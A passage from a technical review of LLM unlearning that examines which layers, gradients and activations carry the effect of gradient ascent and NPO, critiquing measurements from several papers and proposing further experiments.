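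An older measurement shows a large change in the last layer, but not how the change varies with depth. In *Second-Order Information Matters*, Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-Neo-125M on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They then compared the last layer's weights after unlearning with those of a model retrained without the forget set. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 1,176,792 for GA, against 425 and 4,174 for two methods that also use the loss's curvature. Their GA used plain gradient steps with a coefficient of $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

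A divergence above a million is implausible for two ordinary normalised histograms, so the calculation probably used raw counts or another formula. The ranking of the three methods may still be informative. But a histogram records only how many weights have each value, so shuffling all the weights in a layer would ruin the model without changing the histogram. Gu, Sultana and colleagues also showed only the last layer, so GA may have moved the earlier layers just as far from the retrained model.

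### The unembedding and the 0.999 cosine

The main evidence against large changes at the very end of the network is a brief remark by Hong and colleagues. They compared parameters before and after unlearning and found cosine similarities above 0.999 for the unembedding matrix and the normalisation layers, so they left both out of their experiments on MLPs and attention. They applied DPO, NPO and GradDiff to Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, but they don't say which model or loss the figure comes from, or whether the cosine describes the whole matrix or an average over its rows.

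The distinction is important because unlearning a fact may require changes to only a few tokens' rows. Suppose that all $N$ rows have equal length and that unlearning sets $k$ of them to zero while leaving the rest alone. The cosine for the whole matrix is then

$$\cos(W, W') = \frac{N-k}{\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{N-k}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{k}{N}}$$

Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a cosine of 0.999 gives $k = 32{,}000 \times (1 - 0.999^2)$, or about 64 rows. TOFU's smallest task has 40 answers, so this would be enough to zero the row of a distinctive token for every answer. The same cosine would also allow 32 rows to turn through a right angle or 16 to reverse direction. Averaging the cosines of individual rows wouldn't help much, because 32 rows could still turn through a right angle without pulling the average below 0.999.

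Real unlearning need not make such drastic changes. To lower a token's logit by $\delta$ at a final hidden state $h$, the smallest sufficient change to its row is

$$\Delta u_t = -\frac{\delta}{\|h\|^2}\, h$$

which has length $\delta / \|h\|$. If the entries of $h$ have a typical size of 1, its length is 64, and lowering the logit by 5 takes a change of length 0.078. That reduces the token's odds by a factor of about 150. With typical unembedding weights of 0.02, the row changes by about 6%, but the matrix as a whole changes by only 0.03% and its cosine stays above 0.9999999. Even 1,000 edits of this size, each to a different row, would leave the matrix's cosine at about 0.9999. The unembedding could thus do all the work of suppressing a set of answers while easily passing the 0.999 test.

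*GROM* (2026) relies on direct edits of this kind. It unlearns in one step, without gradients. It chooses how the output should shift at each forget-set position, then solves for a weight change that produces the shift, with a penalty on the size of the weight change. One version edits the unembedding to lower the logit of the correct next token, concentrating on tokens distinctive of the forget set. Because the edit is deliberate, it is not evidence that GA or NPO find the same solution, but it shows that the solution is available to them when the unembedding is trainable.

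A stricter version of the cosine test would require every row's cosine similarity to stay above 0.999. This would exclude zeroed and reversed rows, but a row could still turn by 2.6 degrees. With the same assumed sizes, a turn of that size in the least favourable direction would lower the token's logit by about 3.7, dividing its odds by about 40. Hong and colleagues leave open whether such small changes affect behaviour.

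Hong and colleagues also give no cosines for the MLP and attention weights, so the 0.999 figure can't establish that the unembedding changed less than the parts they went on to study. Most weight matrices, including the late MLPs, would probably have cosines near or above 0.999 after a run of about 125 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, like those of Zhang and colleagues on TOFU. If typical weights have a magnitude of 0.02 and every weight moves in one direction throughout, the relative change is about 6% and the cosine is about 0.998. If the gradients have random sign, the cosine is about 0.99998.

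Neglecting the final norm is easier to justify. Cosine similarity is a poor test here too, since it can't detect a common scaling of the gains, which is one of the changes that GA should produce. But the learning rate limits how much the gains change. Assuming rescaled hidden-state entries of size 1 and unembedding weights of size 0.02, changing each of the 4,096 gains by 0.001 in whichever direction most reduced one token's logit would lower that logit by only about 0.08. The same change to each entry of the token's unembedding row would lower it by about 4. The final norm is therefore unlikely to matter much for any particular answer in short runs at low learning rates.

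### Large changes and important ones

The vision-language experiments do not support the idea that a bigger weight change means more unlearning. In a further test, Balaji and colleagues trained only the part of each system that connects image processing to the language model. The total weight change was 13 in LLaVA, where this part is a small two-layer network, 60 in InstructBLIP and 162 in IDEFICS. The rate at which harmful image prompts succeeded fell by 36% in LLaVA, 7% in InstructBLIP and 95% in IDEFICS. Balaji and colleagues explain the results by the capacity of each connecting part, but the larger fall in LLaVA than in InstructBLIP contradicts this. The comparison is rough because the three architectures differ in many ways.

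The location of a change is also a weak guide to the location of knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this by controlling where a model stored its forget-set information. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on TOFU's 10% task, in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the retain set, which produced the retrained model.
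2. They trained it on the forget set, but allowed only a randomly chosen 10% of the MLP value vectors to change. Everything that the model learned from the forget set therefore entered through those vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice, once by updating only those vectors and once by updating a different random 10%.

Updating the vectors that had learned the data did not work clearly better than updating the others, as it should have if unlearning had to act where the information was stored. Lee and colleagues scored each run by the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, where higher is better. With NPO, Llama scored 0.619 when they updated the vectors that had learned the data and 0.625 when they updated the others. With a weighted form of GA, the scores were 0.593 and 0.586, in the same order. Across four unlearning methods and both models, no difference came close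 to statistical significance.

Updating the random vectors also worked about as well as updating the right ones when Lee and colleagues replaced the unlearning loss with one that matched each layer's MLP output to the retrained model's. The later a layer is, the more changes in earlier layers it can compensate for, so late weights could change substantially in response to information that entered elsewhere.

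This experiment provides limited evidence. It used five random seeds, which may be too few to detect a modest difference. Forget quality was far below the conventional threshold of 0.05 in both versions when the model had lost 5% of its utility, so Lee and colleagues were comparing two fairly unsuccessful attempts at unlearning. The experiment also doesn't compare early layers with late ones, because both sets of vectors were spread across the whole network. It does undermine the inference that if weights changed, they must have held the fact.

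### A measurement that would settle the question

No one seems to have published a row-by-row comparison of the unembedding before and after GA or NPO, or a profile that separates attention, MLPs, norms and unembedding when either loss trains every weight. Both would take little compute. A suitable model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, would have separate input and output embeddings, and the runs would cover GA and NPO, each with and without a retain term. Researchers would need to compare the runs at equal forgetting, for example at the same average probability of the forget-set answers, because a run that has barely started to forget will show small changes everywhere.

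The comparison would also need an ordinary training run of the same length and learning rate, to show how much each layer changes without unlearning. A second control is the weight change from the initial fine-tuning on the forget set, which an ideal method would reverse. The copies should be in 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding would erase a change of 0.001 in a norm gain near 1 when the model was saved.

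For the unembedding, the useful quantity is the effect of each row's change on its own token. Write $h$ for the original model's final hidden state after the norm and $\Delta h$ for its change after unlearning. The change in the target's logit then splits exactly into three terms:

$$z'_t - z_t = \Delta u_t \cdot h + u_t \cdot \Delta h + \Delta u_t \cdot \Delta h$$

The first term is the effect of changing the row while keeping the old hidden state, and the second is the effect of changes to everything before the unembedding. The third arises only when both change. Before calculating these terms, researchers should subtract the average row from every row in each model, because adding the same vector to every row doesn't change the probabilities. They could then check whether the rows of forget-set tokens moved further against $h$ than the rows of equally frequent tokens from the retain set.

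Swapping the unembeddings of the original and unlearned models would provide a causal check. The original unembedding in the unlearned model would show how much of the lost probability returns, and the unlearned unembedding in the original model would show how much forgetting it causes by itself. The two results may differ, since each unembedding has adapted to its own model's hidden states. If both effects are small, Hong and colleagues were right to leave the unembedding aside, but if either is large, their experiments on MLPs and attention omit a substantial part of how these methods work.

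## Which layers receive the largest gradients

A layer's gradient measures how strongly a small change to its weights would affect the loss. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which has the most detailed measurements for both GA and NPO, found the largest gradients in the early layers. This contradicts the second part of the late-layer claim, that the largest gradients are near the end of the network. The main exception was the unembedding under GA.

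### The G-effect

Wang and colleagues measure what they call the G-effect (short for gradient effect), the dot product of two gradients:

$$e = \nabla_\theta R(D;\theta)^\top\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D_f;\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the unlearning loss on the forget set, and $R$ is the ordinary next-token loss on a dataset $D$. One small unlearning step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $R$ by about $-\eta e$, so a negative G-effect means the step makes the model worse on $D$. Good unlearning should have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or above on all other data.

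A dot product is a sum over weights, so it splits exactly into contributions from groups of layers. The GA loss is the next-token loss with its sign flipped, so if $D$ is the forget set, the two gradients are the same vector with opposite signs. The contribution of a group of layers $G$ is then minus its squared gradient norm:

$$e_G = -\,\big\|\nabla_{\theta_G} R(D_f;\theta)\big\|^2$$

For NPO, the damping weight $W$ also scales each answer's part of the second gradient.

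### The measurements on Llama-2-7B

The experiment ran each loss on TOFU's 5% task for five epochs, or about 60 steps. Wang and colleagues divided the network into five parts:

| Part | Approximate weights | G-effect under GA | G-effect under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.13 billion | negligible | negligible |
| Layers 1–11 | 2.2 billion | largest of the three layer groups | largest |
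| Layers 12–22 | 2.2 billion | much smaller | smaller |
| Layers 23–33 | 2.0 billion | much smaller | smaller |
| Unembedding | 0.13 billion | large and persistent | negligible |

Llama-2-7B has only 32 layers, so the 33rd may be the final norm. The three layer groups have similar numbers of weights, so size does not explain the early group's larger gradient total. The totals don't show differences between layers within a group, and a single early layer could account for most of the early group's total. The unembedding has about one-seventeenth as many weights as the early group, so a large total there means much larger gradients per weight.

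Under GA, the G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, with its lowest values between steps 20 and 40, and then returned towards zero. The G-effect on retained data followed a similar path, so the steps that raised the loss on the forget set also harmed the model's performance on retained data. NPO's values were much smaller in magnitude and levelled off sooner, by about step 15 when $\beta$ was 1 or 2.

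Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning substantially alters general knowledge stored in the early layers, but the gradients alone don't support this. A change to an early layer passes through every later layer, so the loss may be sensitive to early weights regardless of what information they hold.

The timing of the GA peak is also a problem because the model had gone far beyond forgetting by about step 30, when the average of $1/p$ had passed $10^{17}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for a forget-set token. Wang and colleagues attribute the extreme gradients to the factor $1/p$, but this factor cancels. The gradient of $\log p$ is $1/p$ times the gradient of $p$, which is itself proportional to $p$. At the logits, the error vector for one token has length at most $\sqrt{2}$.

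This limits how much of the peak the unembedding can explain. If the loss is an average over tokens and the 4,096 entries of the final hidden state have a typical size of 1, the unembedding's contribution can't go below about −8,200, roughly one-fortieth of the peak. The rest must have come from earlier parts of the network, after the layers above them amplified the backpropagated error signal. The peak therefore mostly reflects the network's instability and is weak evidence about which layers GA initially used to lower the answers' probability.

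The NPO result is better evidence because NPO keeps the model much closer to the original. The early layers also had the largest G-effect under NPO. The first NPO step is identical to the first GA step, so GA probably also begins with its largest gradients in the early layers.

### The unembedding under GA and NPO

Under GA, the unembedding's G-effect stayed large after the effects in other parts of the model had faded. Wang and colleagues suggest that the output layer, as a linear map, keeps rescaling the logits because the GA loss has no lower limit. This fits Garg and colleagues' proof that unlimited ascent makes the weights or gradients of a plain network's final layer grow. But Garg and colleagues expect this growth to start in the final layer and spread backwards, whereas in Llama-2-7B the early layers had the most extreme gradients and the unembedding's gradients lasted longest.

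GA's gradient can persist without rescaling. Once a target token is improbable, the gradient on its unembedding row is almost exactly the final hidden state $h$, however far the row has moved. Averaging over many positions shrinks this gradient if the hidden states differ, but a collapsed model may produce similar hidden states at every position. Under the same assumptions as before, if the model predicts one junk token after every prompt, that token's row alone contributes about −4,100 to the G-effect.

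Earlier layers have no such minimum. The final norm divides their error signal by the size of the residual stream, so their gradients shrink if GA makes the stream grow. The unembedding's gradient is not divided this way, because the unembedding receives the vector after normalisation. It could therefore be the only part left with a sizeable gradient. Tracking the size of the residual stream during a GA run would test this explanation.

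NPO mostly avoids this phase. At the start, memorised tokens produce an error of only about 0.01 at the logits, so the unembedding's G-effect is below 1 in magnitude under either loss. The G-effect becomes large only when the targets are improbable, and by then NPO's damping weight has fallen almost to zero. When $\beta$ is small, the damping takes effect later, and Wang and colleagues found that NPO behaved more like GA in this case.

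The difference between GA and NPO at the unembedding may thus depend on how far each run goes. In that case, stopping GA once the answers had become moderately unlikely would also leave a small gradient there. Comparing the two methods at equal forgetting would show whether any difference remains.

### From gradients to weight changes

The derivation of the G-effect assumes plain gradient descent, but Wang and colleagues list AdamW as their default optimizer. If an early layer's gradients are 100 times as large as those of a late layer of the same size, the early layer's G-effect is 10,000 times as large. In the first AdamW step, however, the early layer's weights move no further than the late layer's, so its effect on the loss is only 100 times as large.

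The default settings also clip the gradient, scaling the whole vector down whenever its norm exceeds 1. At GA's peak the norm is about 590 (the square root of 350,000), so clipping would divide every layer's gradient, including those that had not grown, by about that much. AdamW compares each weight's gradient with its own recent values, so a burst of huge gradients in early layers could temporarily shrink the late layers' updates.

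Wang and colleagues name a further limitation. Over a whole run, the change in performance depends on a matrix

$$A = I - \eta \sum_t \nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}(S_t;\theta_0)$$

where $S_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $\theta_0$ the original weights. The second derivatives describe how the gradient changes as the weights move. The G-effect replaces $A$ with a constant, on the assumption that its eigenvalues are nearly equal. This is least safe where the loss curves sharply, which may well be in the same layers where GA's gradients exploded. Recomputing the G-effect at every step reduces the error, but a single large step can still depart from the first-order estimate. The authors also concede that next-token loss can be a misleading measure of what a model knows.

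Early layers can therefore have larger gradients while late weights change more, as in the comparison of NPO with REPO. The size of AdamW's updates depends more on how steady the gradients are than on how large they are, so the late weights would change more if their gradients were smaller but steadier. The two experiments also used different forget sets, and the weight comparison used relative distances.

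The evidence still conflicts on which layers' weights contribute most to forgetting. A layer's immediate contribution depends on both how far its weights move and how sensitive the loss is to those changes. NPO changed the weights only somewhat more in later blocks, so if the gradients in the same run were several times larger in early blocks, the early weights could still account for most of the rise in the forget-set loss.

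Researchers could measure this directly with a small change to the G-effect. They would replace the gradient of the unlearning loss with the actual AdamW step, then add up each layer's dot products over the run. For small steps, each layer's total would approximate its share of the whole increase in loss.

### Late gradients in an image classifier

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, report gradients strongly concentrated in the late layers, but in an image classifier. The classifier, ResNet-18, has an initial convolution, four stages named layer 1 to layer 4, and a classification head. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the gradient of the ordinary classification loss on the class to forget. GA's first step would use this gradient with the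 opposite sign, but their unlearning runs trained on random wrong labels instead.

Layer 3, layer 4 and the head together accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient norm. On CIFAR-100, they accounted for about 81%. The shares were similar for the retained classes, at 95% and 79% respectively, so the pattern isn't specific to the data being forgotten.

This concentration mostly reflects the larger number of weights in the later parts. Going by the paper's figures, layer 3, layer 4 and the head hold about 94% of the weights. The average squared gradient per weight is therefore higher in the earlier parts than in the later ones, by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by a factor of more than three on CIFAR-100. Llama's layers are all the same size, so the total for its last third is not inflated by a larger number of weights.

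The tasks also differ in how similar the examples to forget are. All 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to forget have the same label, and after long training a classifier tends to give images of one class very similar final features. Their gradients in the last layers should therefore point in similar directions and add up. TOFU's answers contain many different target tokens in different contexts, so more of the gradient at the output should cancel when averaged. Habbati and colleagues tested no transformers and warn that other architectures may distribute their gradients differently.

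Their experiments also show that a layer can have a large gradient without being necessary for forgetting. When they froze layer 4 and the head, leaving about 25% of the weights trainable, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs. Freezing these layers slowed forgetting somewhat, from a median of one epoch to a median of two to three on CIFAR-100.

### Later measurements on language models

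Two methods from 2026 use gradients to decide which layers of a language model to update. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, give each layer the score

$$\mathrm{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_\ell} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}\|}{\|\nabla_{\theta_\ell} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}\| + \varepsilon}$$

where both losses are ordinary next-token losses and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They calculate the scores once, before unlearning, and then update only the layers with the highest ones. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, rank layers by the same ratio.

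Ranjan and colleagues describe the highest-scoring layers in Llama-3.2-1B as middle to late. This is consistent with the large early gradients in Llama-2-7B, because the score is the forget gradient divided by the retain gradient, which can be high even when both are small. For example, an early layer with a forget gradient of 10 and a retain gradient of 10 would score 1, while a late layer with gradients of 2 and 1 would score 2. Early layers may have large gradients on all text. The score identifies layers where unlearning should do less collateral damage, and these may not be the layers with the largest forget gradients.

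Their test of layer choice is harder to reconcile with the G-effect results. They scored, from 0 to 10, how closely the model's output still matched the TOFU forget-set text. The original model scored 5.80. Updating four high-scoring middle-to-late layers reduced this to 1.42 and left utility almost unchanged. Updating the first four layers reduced it only to 4.80 and lowered utility from 2.90 to 2.05. If the early layers had the largest forget gradients, updating them should have easily lowered the answers' probability.

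The training objective may explain part of the gap. It combined GA, a term that pushed outputs on forget-set prompts away from the original model's, and ordinary training on the retain set. If forget-set and retained text depend on the same early weights, the retain term would counteract the changes that forgetting requires there. The scores may also be unreliable, because Ranjan and colleagues report exactly the same four scores for the original Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, news articles, the Harry Potter books and a privacy benchmark, which is very unlikely for such different datasets.

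## Which activations carry the change in behaviour

Hong and colleagues looked for the part of the forward pass that turns a known answer into a different one, which weight changes and gradients don't show. They put one piece of the original model's computation back into an unlearned model and measured how much of the original output returned. The technique is called activation patching when the piece is an activation, and they call it parameter restoration when the piece is a weight matrix.

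### Restoring one component at a time

If $\Delta$ denotes the change from the original to the unlearned model, the change in an MLP's output $\sum_i c_i v_i$ splits exactly into three terms:

$$\Delta m = \sum_i \Delta c_i\, v_i + \sum_i c_i\, \Delta v_i + \sum_i \Delta c_i\, \Delta v_i$$

In the first term, the model uses its old value vectors in different amounts. In the second, the value vectors themselves have changed. The third appears only when both have. Attention can also change, so the experiment has three components to restore: coefficients, value vectors and attention states. It works as follows:

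1. Unlearn a concept with DPO or GradDiff.
2. Run the original model on text about the concept and record its coefficients and attention states.
3. Run the unlearned model on the same text, but overwrite its coefficients or attention states in a window of five layers with the recorded ones. Value vectors are weights, so for these, copy the original matrices into the window instead.
4. Let the rest of the unlearned model run as usual, and compare its output with the original model's.
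5. Repeat with the window at other depths.

Hong and colleagues did this for ten concepts in Llama-2-7B-chat and ten in OLMo-7B. Their Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS) is one minus a ratio of losses:

$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{loss}_{\mathrm{restored}}}{\mathrm{loss}_{\mathrm{unlearned}}}$$

The loss measures how far a model's output on the concept is from the original model's. A score of 0 means that the restoration did not reduce the loss, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the original output. If the loss falls from 5 to 1, the score is 0.8. Under a squared-error loss, the errors are then still about 45% as large as before. The score does not measure how much the model had forgotten. A badly damaged model starts with a larger loss, so at the same score it remains further from the original.

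Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients of just the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more, and restoring attention states along with the coefficients raised the score above 0.9.

Neither of the two losses is plain GA or NPO. DPO also trains the model to prefer a replacement answer, and the late coefficients may be partly producing that answer. Hong and colleagues used NPO only in their behavioural tests, where they found that unlearning also affected unrelated knowledge and abilities. The patching evidence therefore extends to NPO only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable at the start of a run, when NPO and GA take the same step, but weakens as their weights diverge.

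### What the late coefficients show

The high scores do support one part of the late-layer claim. Suppose the restoration covers layers 30 to 32 of Llama-2-7B. The final residual stream is then

$$h_{32} = h_{29} + \sum_{\ell=30}^{32} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Restoring the coefficients returns the three MLP outputs $m_\ell$ roughly to their original values. The residual stream entering these layers, $h_{29}$, and the attention outputs $a_\ell$ remain those of the unlearned model. A score of 0.8 means these remaining differences account for only a fifth of the loss. The first 29 layers could still have caused the forgetting, but mostly by changing what the last three MLPs compute rather than by adding directly to the final vector.

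Restoring the coefficients also gives better evidence about the value vectors than restoring the vectors themselves, which scored near zero. When a coefficient has fallen to zero, its value vector contributes nothing to the output, so restoring the vector has no effect even if unlearning had changed it completely. Restoring the coefficients lets the unlearned model's own value vectors contribute again. In the last few layers, this reproduced most of the original output, so those vectors must still add much the same content to the residual stream. The evidence is much weaker for earlier layers, where restoring the coefficients scored lower.

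Hong and colleagues left the unembedding and final norm out of the experiment because their cosine similarities exceeded 0.999. Every restoration kept the unlearned versions of both, so restoring activations could not have brought the score above 0.9 if changes to the unembedding had caused most of the forgetting. This is a stronger reason to neglect the unembedding than its cosine similarity, although a loss averaged over the whole vocabulary could still miss a change to the rows of a few important tokens.

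Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, summarise their finding by saying that unlearning changes final-layer coefficients but not the value vectors, and leaves "stored knowledge intact". Their experiment shows only that value vectors in the last layers can still help to produce the answer when they receive the original coefficients. The unlearned model may no longer be able to compute those coefficients. Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, inspect value vectors directly by translating them into vocabulary tokens, and also find traces of the concepts after unlearning. This method has the same limitation, because a value vector that favours the right tokens has no effect unless some input activates it.

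### Which weights caused the change

A late coefficient depends on the late key and on the residual stream that reaches it. Restoring the coefficient therefore restores whatever the original model's earlier layers computed for that MLP, including what the unlearned model can no longer compute.

The problem appears in a toy network where an early layer writes a signal of 2 into the residual stream. A late MLP multiplies the signal by a key of 1, giving a coefficient of 2, and its value vector adds 5 to the target's logit per unit of the coefficient, so the original logit is 10. Unlearning could reduce the logit to 0 either by changing the early weights to remove the signal or by setting the late key to 0. The table gives the target's logit after restoring each part of the unlearned model.

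| Restored part | Logit if the early weights had changed | Logit if the late key had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late value vector | 0 | 0 |
| Late coefficient | 10 | 10 |
| Late key | 0 | 10 |
| Early weights | 10 | 0 |

The first two rows match the pattern that Hong and colleagues found, and they are identical whether the early weights or the late key changed. In the first case, no late weight changed, and the unlearned model no longer computes the signal anywhere. In the second, the early layers still supply the full signal, but the late MLP no longer responds to it. The experiment therefore shows where the effect passes through the network, but not which weights caused it or whether the earlier layers still encode the answer.

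The same problem affects the contrast between 0.001 and 0.8. Restoring value vectors undoes the change to only one type of weight matrix in a few layers, whereas restoring coefficients cancels, at those MLPs, the combined effect of all the weight changes that lead up to them. For this reason alone, restoring an activation will often recover more than restoring a single type of weight. Restoring the late keys might also give a score near zero if the fall in the coefficients came from many small changes throughout the network.

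The test in the last two rows of the table still needs to be run on real weights. Researchers would copy the original key matrices into the last three layers of the unlearned model and let the model compute all its activations itself. In a separate run, they would instead restore all the weights of the earlier layers. If restoring the keys recovered most of the output, the late weights would be responsible for the change, and the residual stream reaching them would still have to contain the information they need. If restoring the earlier weights recovered most of it, the late coefficients would only be passing on a change made in earlier layers. A third run restoring the late attention weights would also be useful, because the late coefficients depend on what attention adds to the stream as well. These runs require only saved copies of the two models and no further training, so GA and NPO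 would be easy to include.

Lower scores for earlier windows don't rule out an early cause either, because the restored signal still passes through later layers with unlearned weights, which can suppress it again. One could test for an early cause by patching in the opposite direction, inserting the unlearned model's activations into the original model one window at a time. If early activations from the unlearned model were enough to stop the original model from giving the answer, the early layers would have contributed to the change, even if restoring them alone did not bring the answer back.

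### Representations that change near the end

A second type of evidence compares hidden states without intervening in the computation. In the vision-language experiments that combined GA with refusal training, Balaji and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for two sets of representations. They ran the original and unlearned models on the same inputs and collected each layer's hidden states in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

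$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The score is close to 1 when the relative similarities between inputs are nearly the same in the original and unlearned models. Balaji and colleagues used 100 samples each of harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images. They used a debiased version of CKA, which matters here because the ordinary formula tends to inflate scores when there are far fewer samples than dimensions.

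In all three systems, CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply in the final ones. It dropped most for harmful inputs of the kind used in unlearning, so the change was at least partly specific to the forget set. InstructBLIP's representations changed the most and from the earliest point, about layer 20. The weight changes were also largest in late layers, from 24 to 31. As with the weights, the refusal term may have caused part of the change in representations, since a model that starts its answers to harmful requests with the same stock phrase will have more similar final hidden states for all of them.

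CKA can stay at 1 when representations change, although Balaji and colleagues write that a score of 1 means they are unchanged. Adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't affect the score, because CKA subtracts the column means. Rotating all the hidden states together or multiplying them by a common factor doesn't affect it either. But a shift or rotation would change the next layer's output, because that layer's keys still point in their old directions. Early layers could therefore change the coefficients of late MLPs without a visible drop in CKA.

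CKA can also miss the removal of a specific piece of information. Suppose hidden states vary along several independent directions, with variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, and unlearning erases direction $k$ entirely. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

Erasing one of ten equally strong directions gives a CKA of 0.949. Erasing one of two directions gives a CKA of 0.995 if the erased one has a tenth of the other's variance. A fact about one invented author is likely to account for a much smaller share of the variation than either of these erased directions, so even removing it completely might not lower CKA noticeably.

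One of Balaji and colleagues' own results suggests that CKA may reveal little about behaviour. After unlearning on text alone, the success rate of harmful image prompts in LLaVA fell from 86% to 1%, while CKA for the visual representations was still 0.95. They attribute this to a decision boundary at the output layer that text and images share. But the unembedding and final norm were frozen, so any such boundary stayed fixed and the hidden states must have moved across it. If behaviour can change almost completely while CKA stays at 0.95, similar values in earlier layers can't show that those layers didn't contribute to the change.

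Lee, Kim and Jo tested CKA as a detector of retained knowledge on 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, half of which had trained on TOFU's forget set. They calculated each model's similarity to the retrained model layer by layer, then checked how well the combined score separated the two groups. CKA scored 0.648, the lowest of the 20 measures they compared, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. TOFU's fictional authors are a small part of what a model represents, so this poor result fits the calculation above.

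### When the changes extend deeper

The late drop in CKA can vary even when the loss is the same. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied GA, NPO and several variants to text-only models. They compared representations layer by layer using CKA and measures based on principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most. The size of the change depended on the learning rate and the number of unlearning requests the model had processed.

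Xu and colleagues tested GA on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model that originally predicted 78.9% of tokens in the forget set correctly. After 100 successive unlearning requests at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, accuracy fell to 9.1%, but brief retraining returned it to 80.0%. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, accuracy fell to 0, and the same kind of retraining raised it only to 2.1%. They found that models that recovered had largely kept the structure of their representations, while those that did not recover had changed substantially internally.

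NPO was less destructive at both learning rates. At the lower rate, accuracy fell to 51.0% and recovered to 82.7%. At the higher rate, it fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 57.0%. The learning rate therefore affects how permanent the damage is under NPO as well.

Xu and colleagues attribute the recoverable cases to small weight changes near the output layer, which can distort predictions while leaving the underlying features intact. Late changes would be enough to produce this pattern, but small early changes with large downstream effects could also produce it. The GA runs also went well past selective forgetting. At the lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, so most of what the model no longer expressed was unrelated to the forget set. A layer profile from such a run therefore mainly describes the breakdown of the whole model.

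Learning rates for full fine-tuning are not directly comparable to those for the adapters that Balaji and colleagues trained. Even so, the middle layers of their models may have kept a CKA near 1 partly because the training was gentle, regardless of the loss function.

### NPO's effect on unrelated prompts

For NPO, the most direct evidence about the end of the network comes from *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2026). Chen, Pal and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish original from unlearned models by their text or by their pre-logit activations, the vectors that the unembedding receives. Accuracy exceeded 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

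To see what the classifiers might be detecting, Chen and colleagues compared activations from the two versions of Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model. The forget set came from WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge, and the unrelated prompts were general-knowledge questions. They arranged the activations in a matrix $A$, subtracted the mean, and computed the singular value decomposition $A = U \Sigma V^\top$. The first column of $V$, $v_1$, is the direction along which the activations vary most. The projection $A v_1$ gives one number per response, and comparing the distributions of these numbers shows whether the two models differ along that direction.

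After NPO, the final-layer activations visibly shifted along the leading direction, even on the unrelated questions. After RMU, which pushes intermediate hidden states towards a random vector, the final-layer activations showed no such shift, but those of the MLP output projection in layer 13 did.

Part of NPO's effect on the final activations is therefore not specific to the forget set. In the simplest case, unlearning adds the same vector $b$ to the final hidden state for every prompt. Each token's logit then changes by a fixed amount:

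$$z'_w = z_w + u_w \cdot b$$

Tokens whose unembedding rows point along $b$ become more likely regardless of the question. A strong offset could contribute to what Gu, Du and colleagues observed in Zephyr after NPO, where probability concentrated on a few irrelevant tokens. CKA would not detect the offset because it subtracts each model's mean activation separately. The real shift probably varies between prompts, but CKA would still not detect the part they share.

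A shift in the final layer may begin in an earlier one. Chen and colleagues report that the traces of unlearning are embedded in intermediate activations and spread nonlinearly to the final layer. To see where NPO's shift enters the residual stream and whether later layers amplify it, one could run both models on the same unrelated text and subtract the original model's average hidden state from the unlearned model's at every layer.

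## What the intermediate layers still encode

GA and NPO suppress information rather than remove it if the hidden states that reach the late layers still encode it. For example, if layer 20 of an unlearned model still encodes "Historical" as Carmen Montenegro's genre, changes in layers 21 to 32 can only keep the word out of the output. Researchers have tested for remaining information by projecting hidden states through the unembedding, patching them into another model, and training probes on them. The results sometimes conflict, partly because the methods use different criteria for whether a fact is encoded.

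### Reading a hidden state through the unembedding

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one:

$$z_w^{(\ell)} = u_w \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The formula gives the model's actual logits at the last layer. At an earlier layer, it gives the logits the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The table shows invented lens logits for an unlearned model with 32 layers and a three-token vocabulary.

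| Layer | "Historical" (target) | "Science" | "Crime" | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
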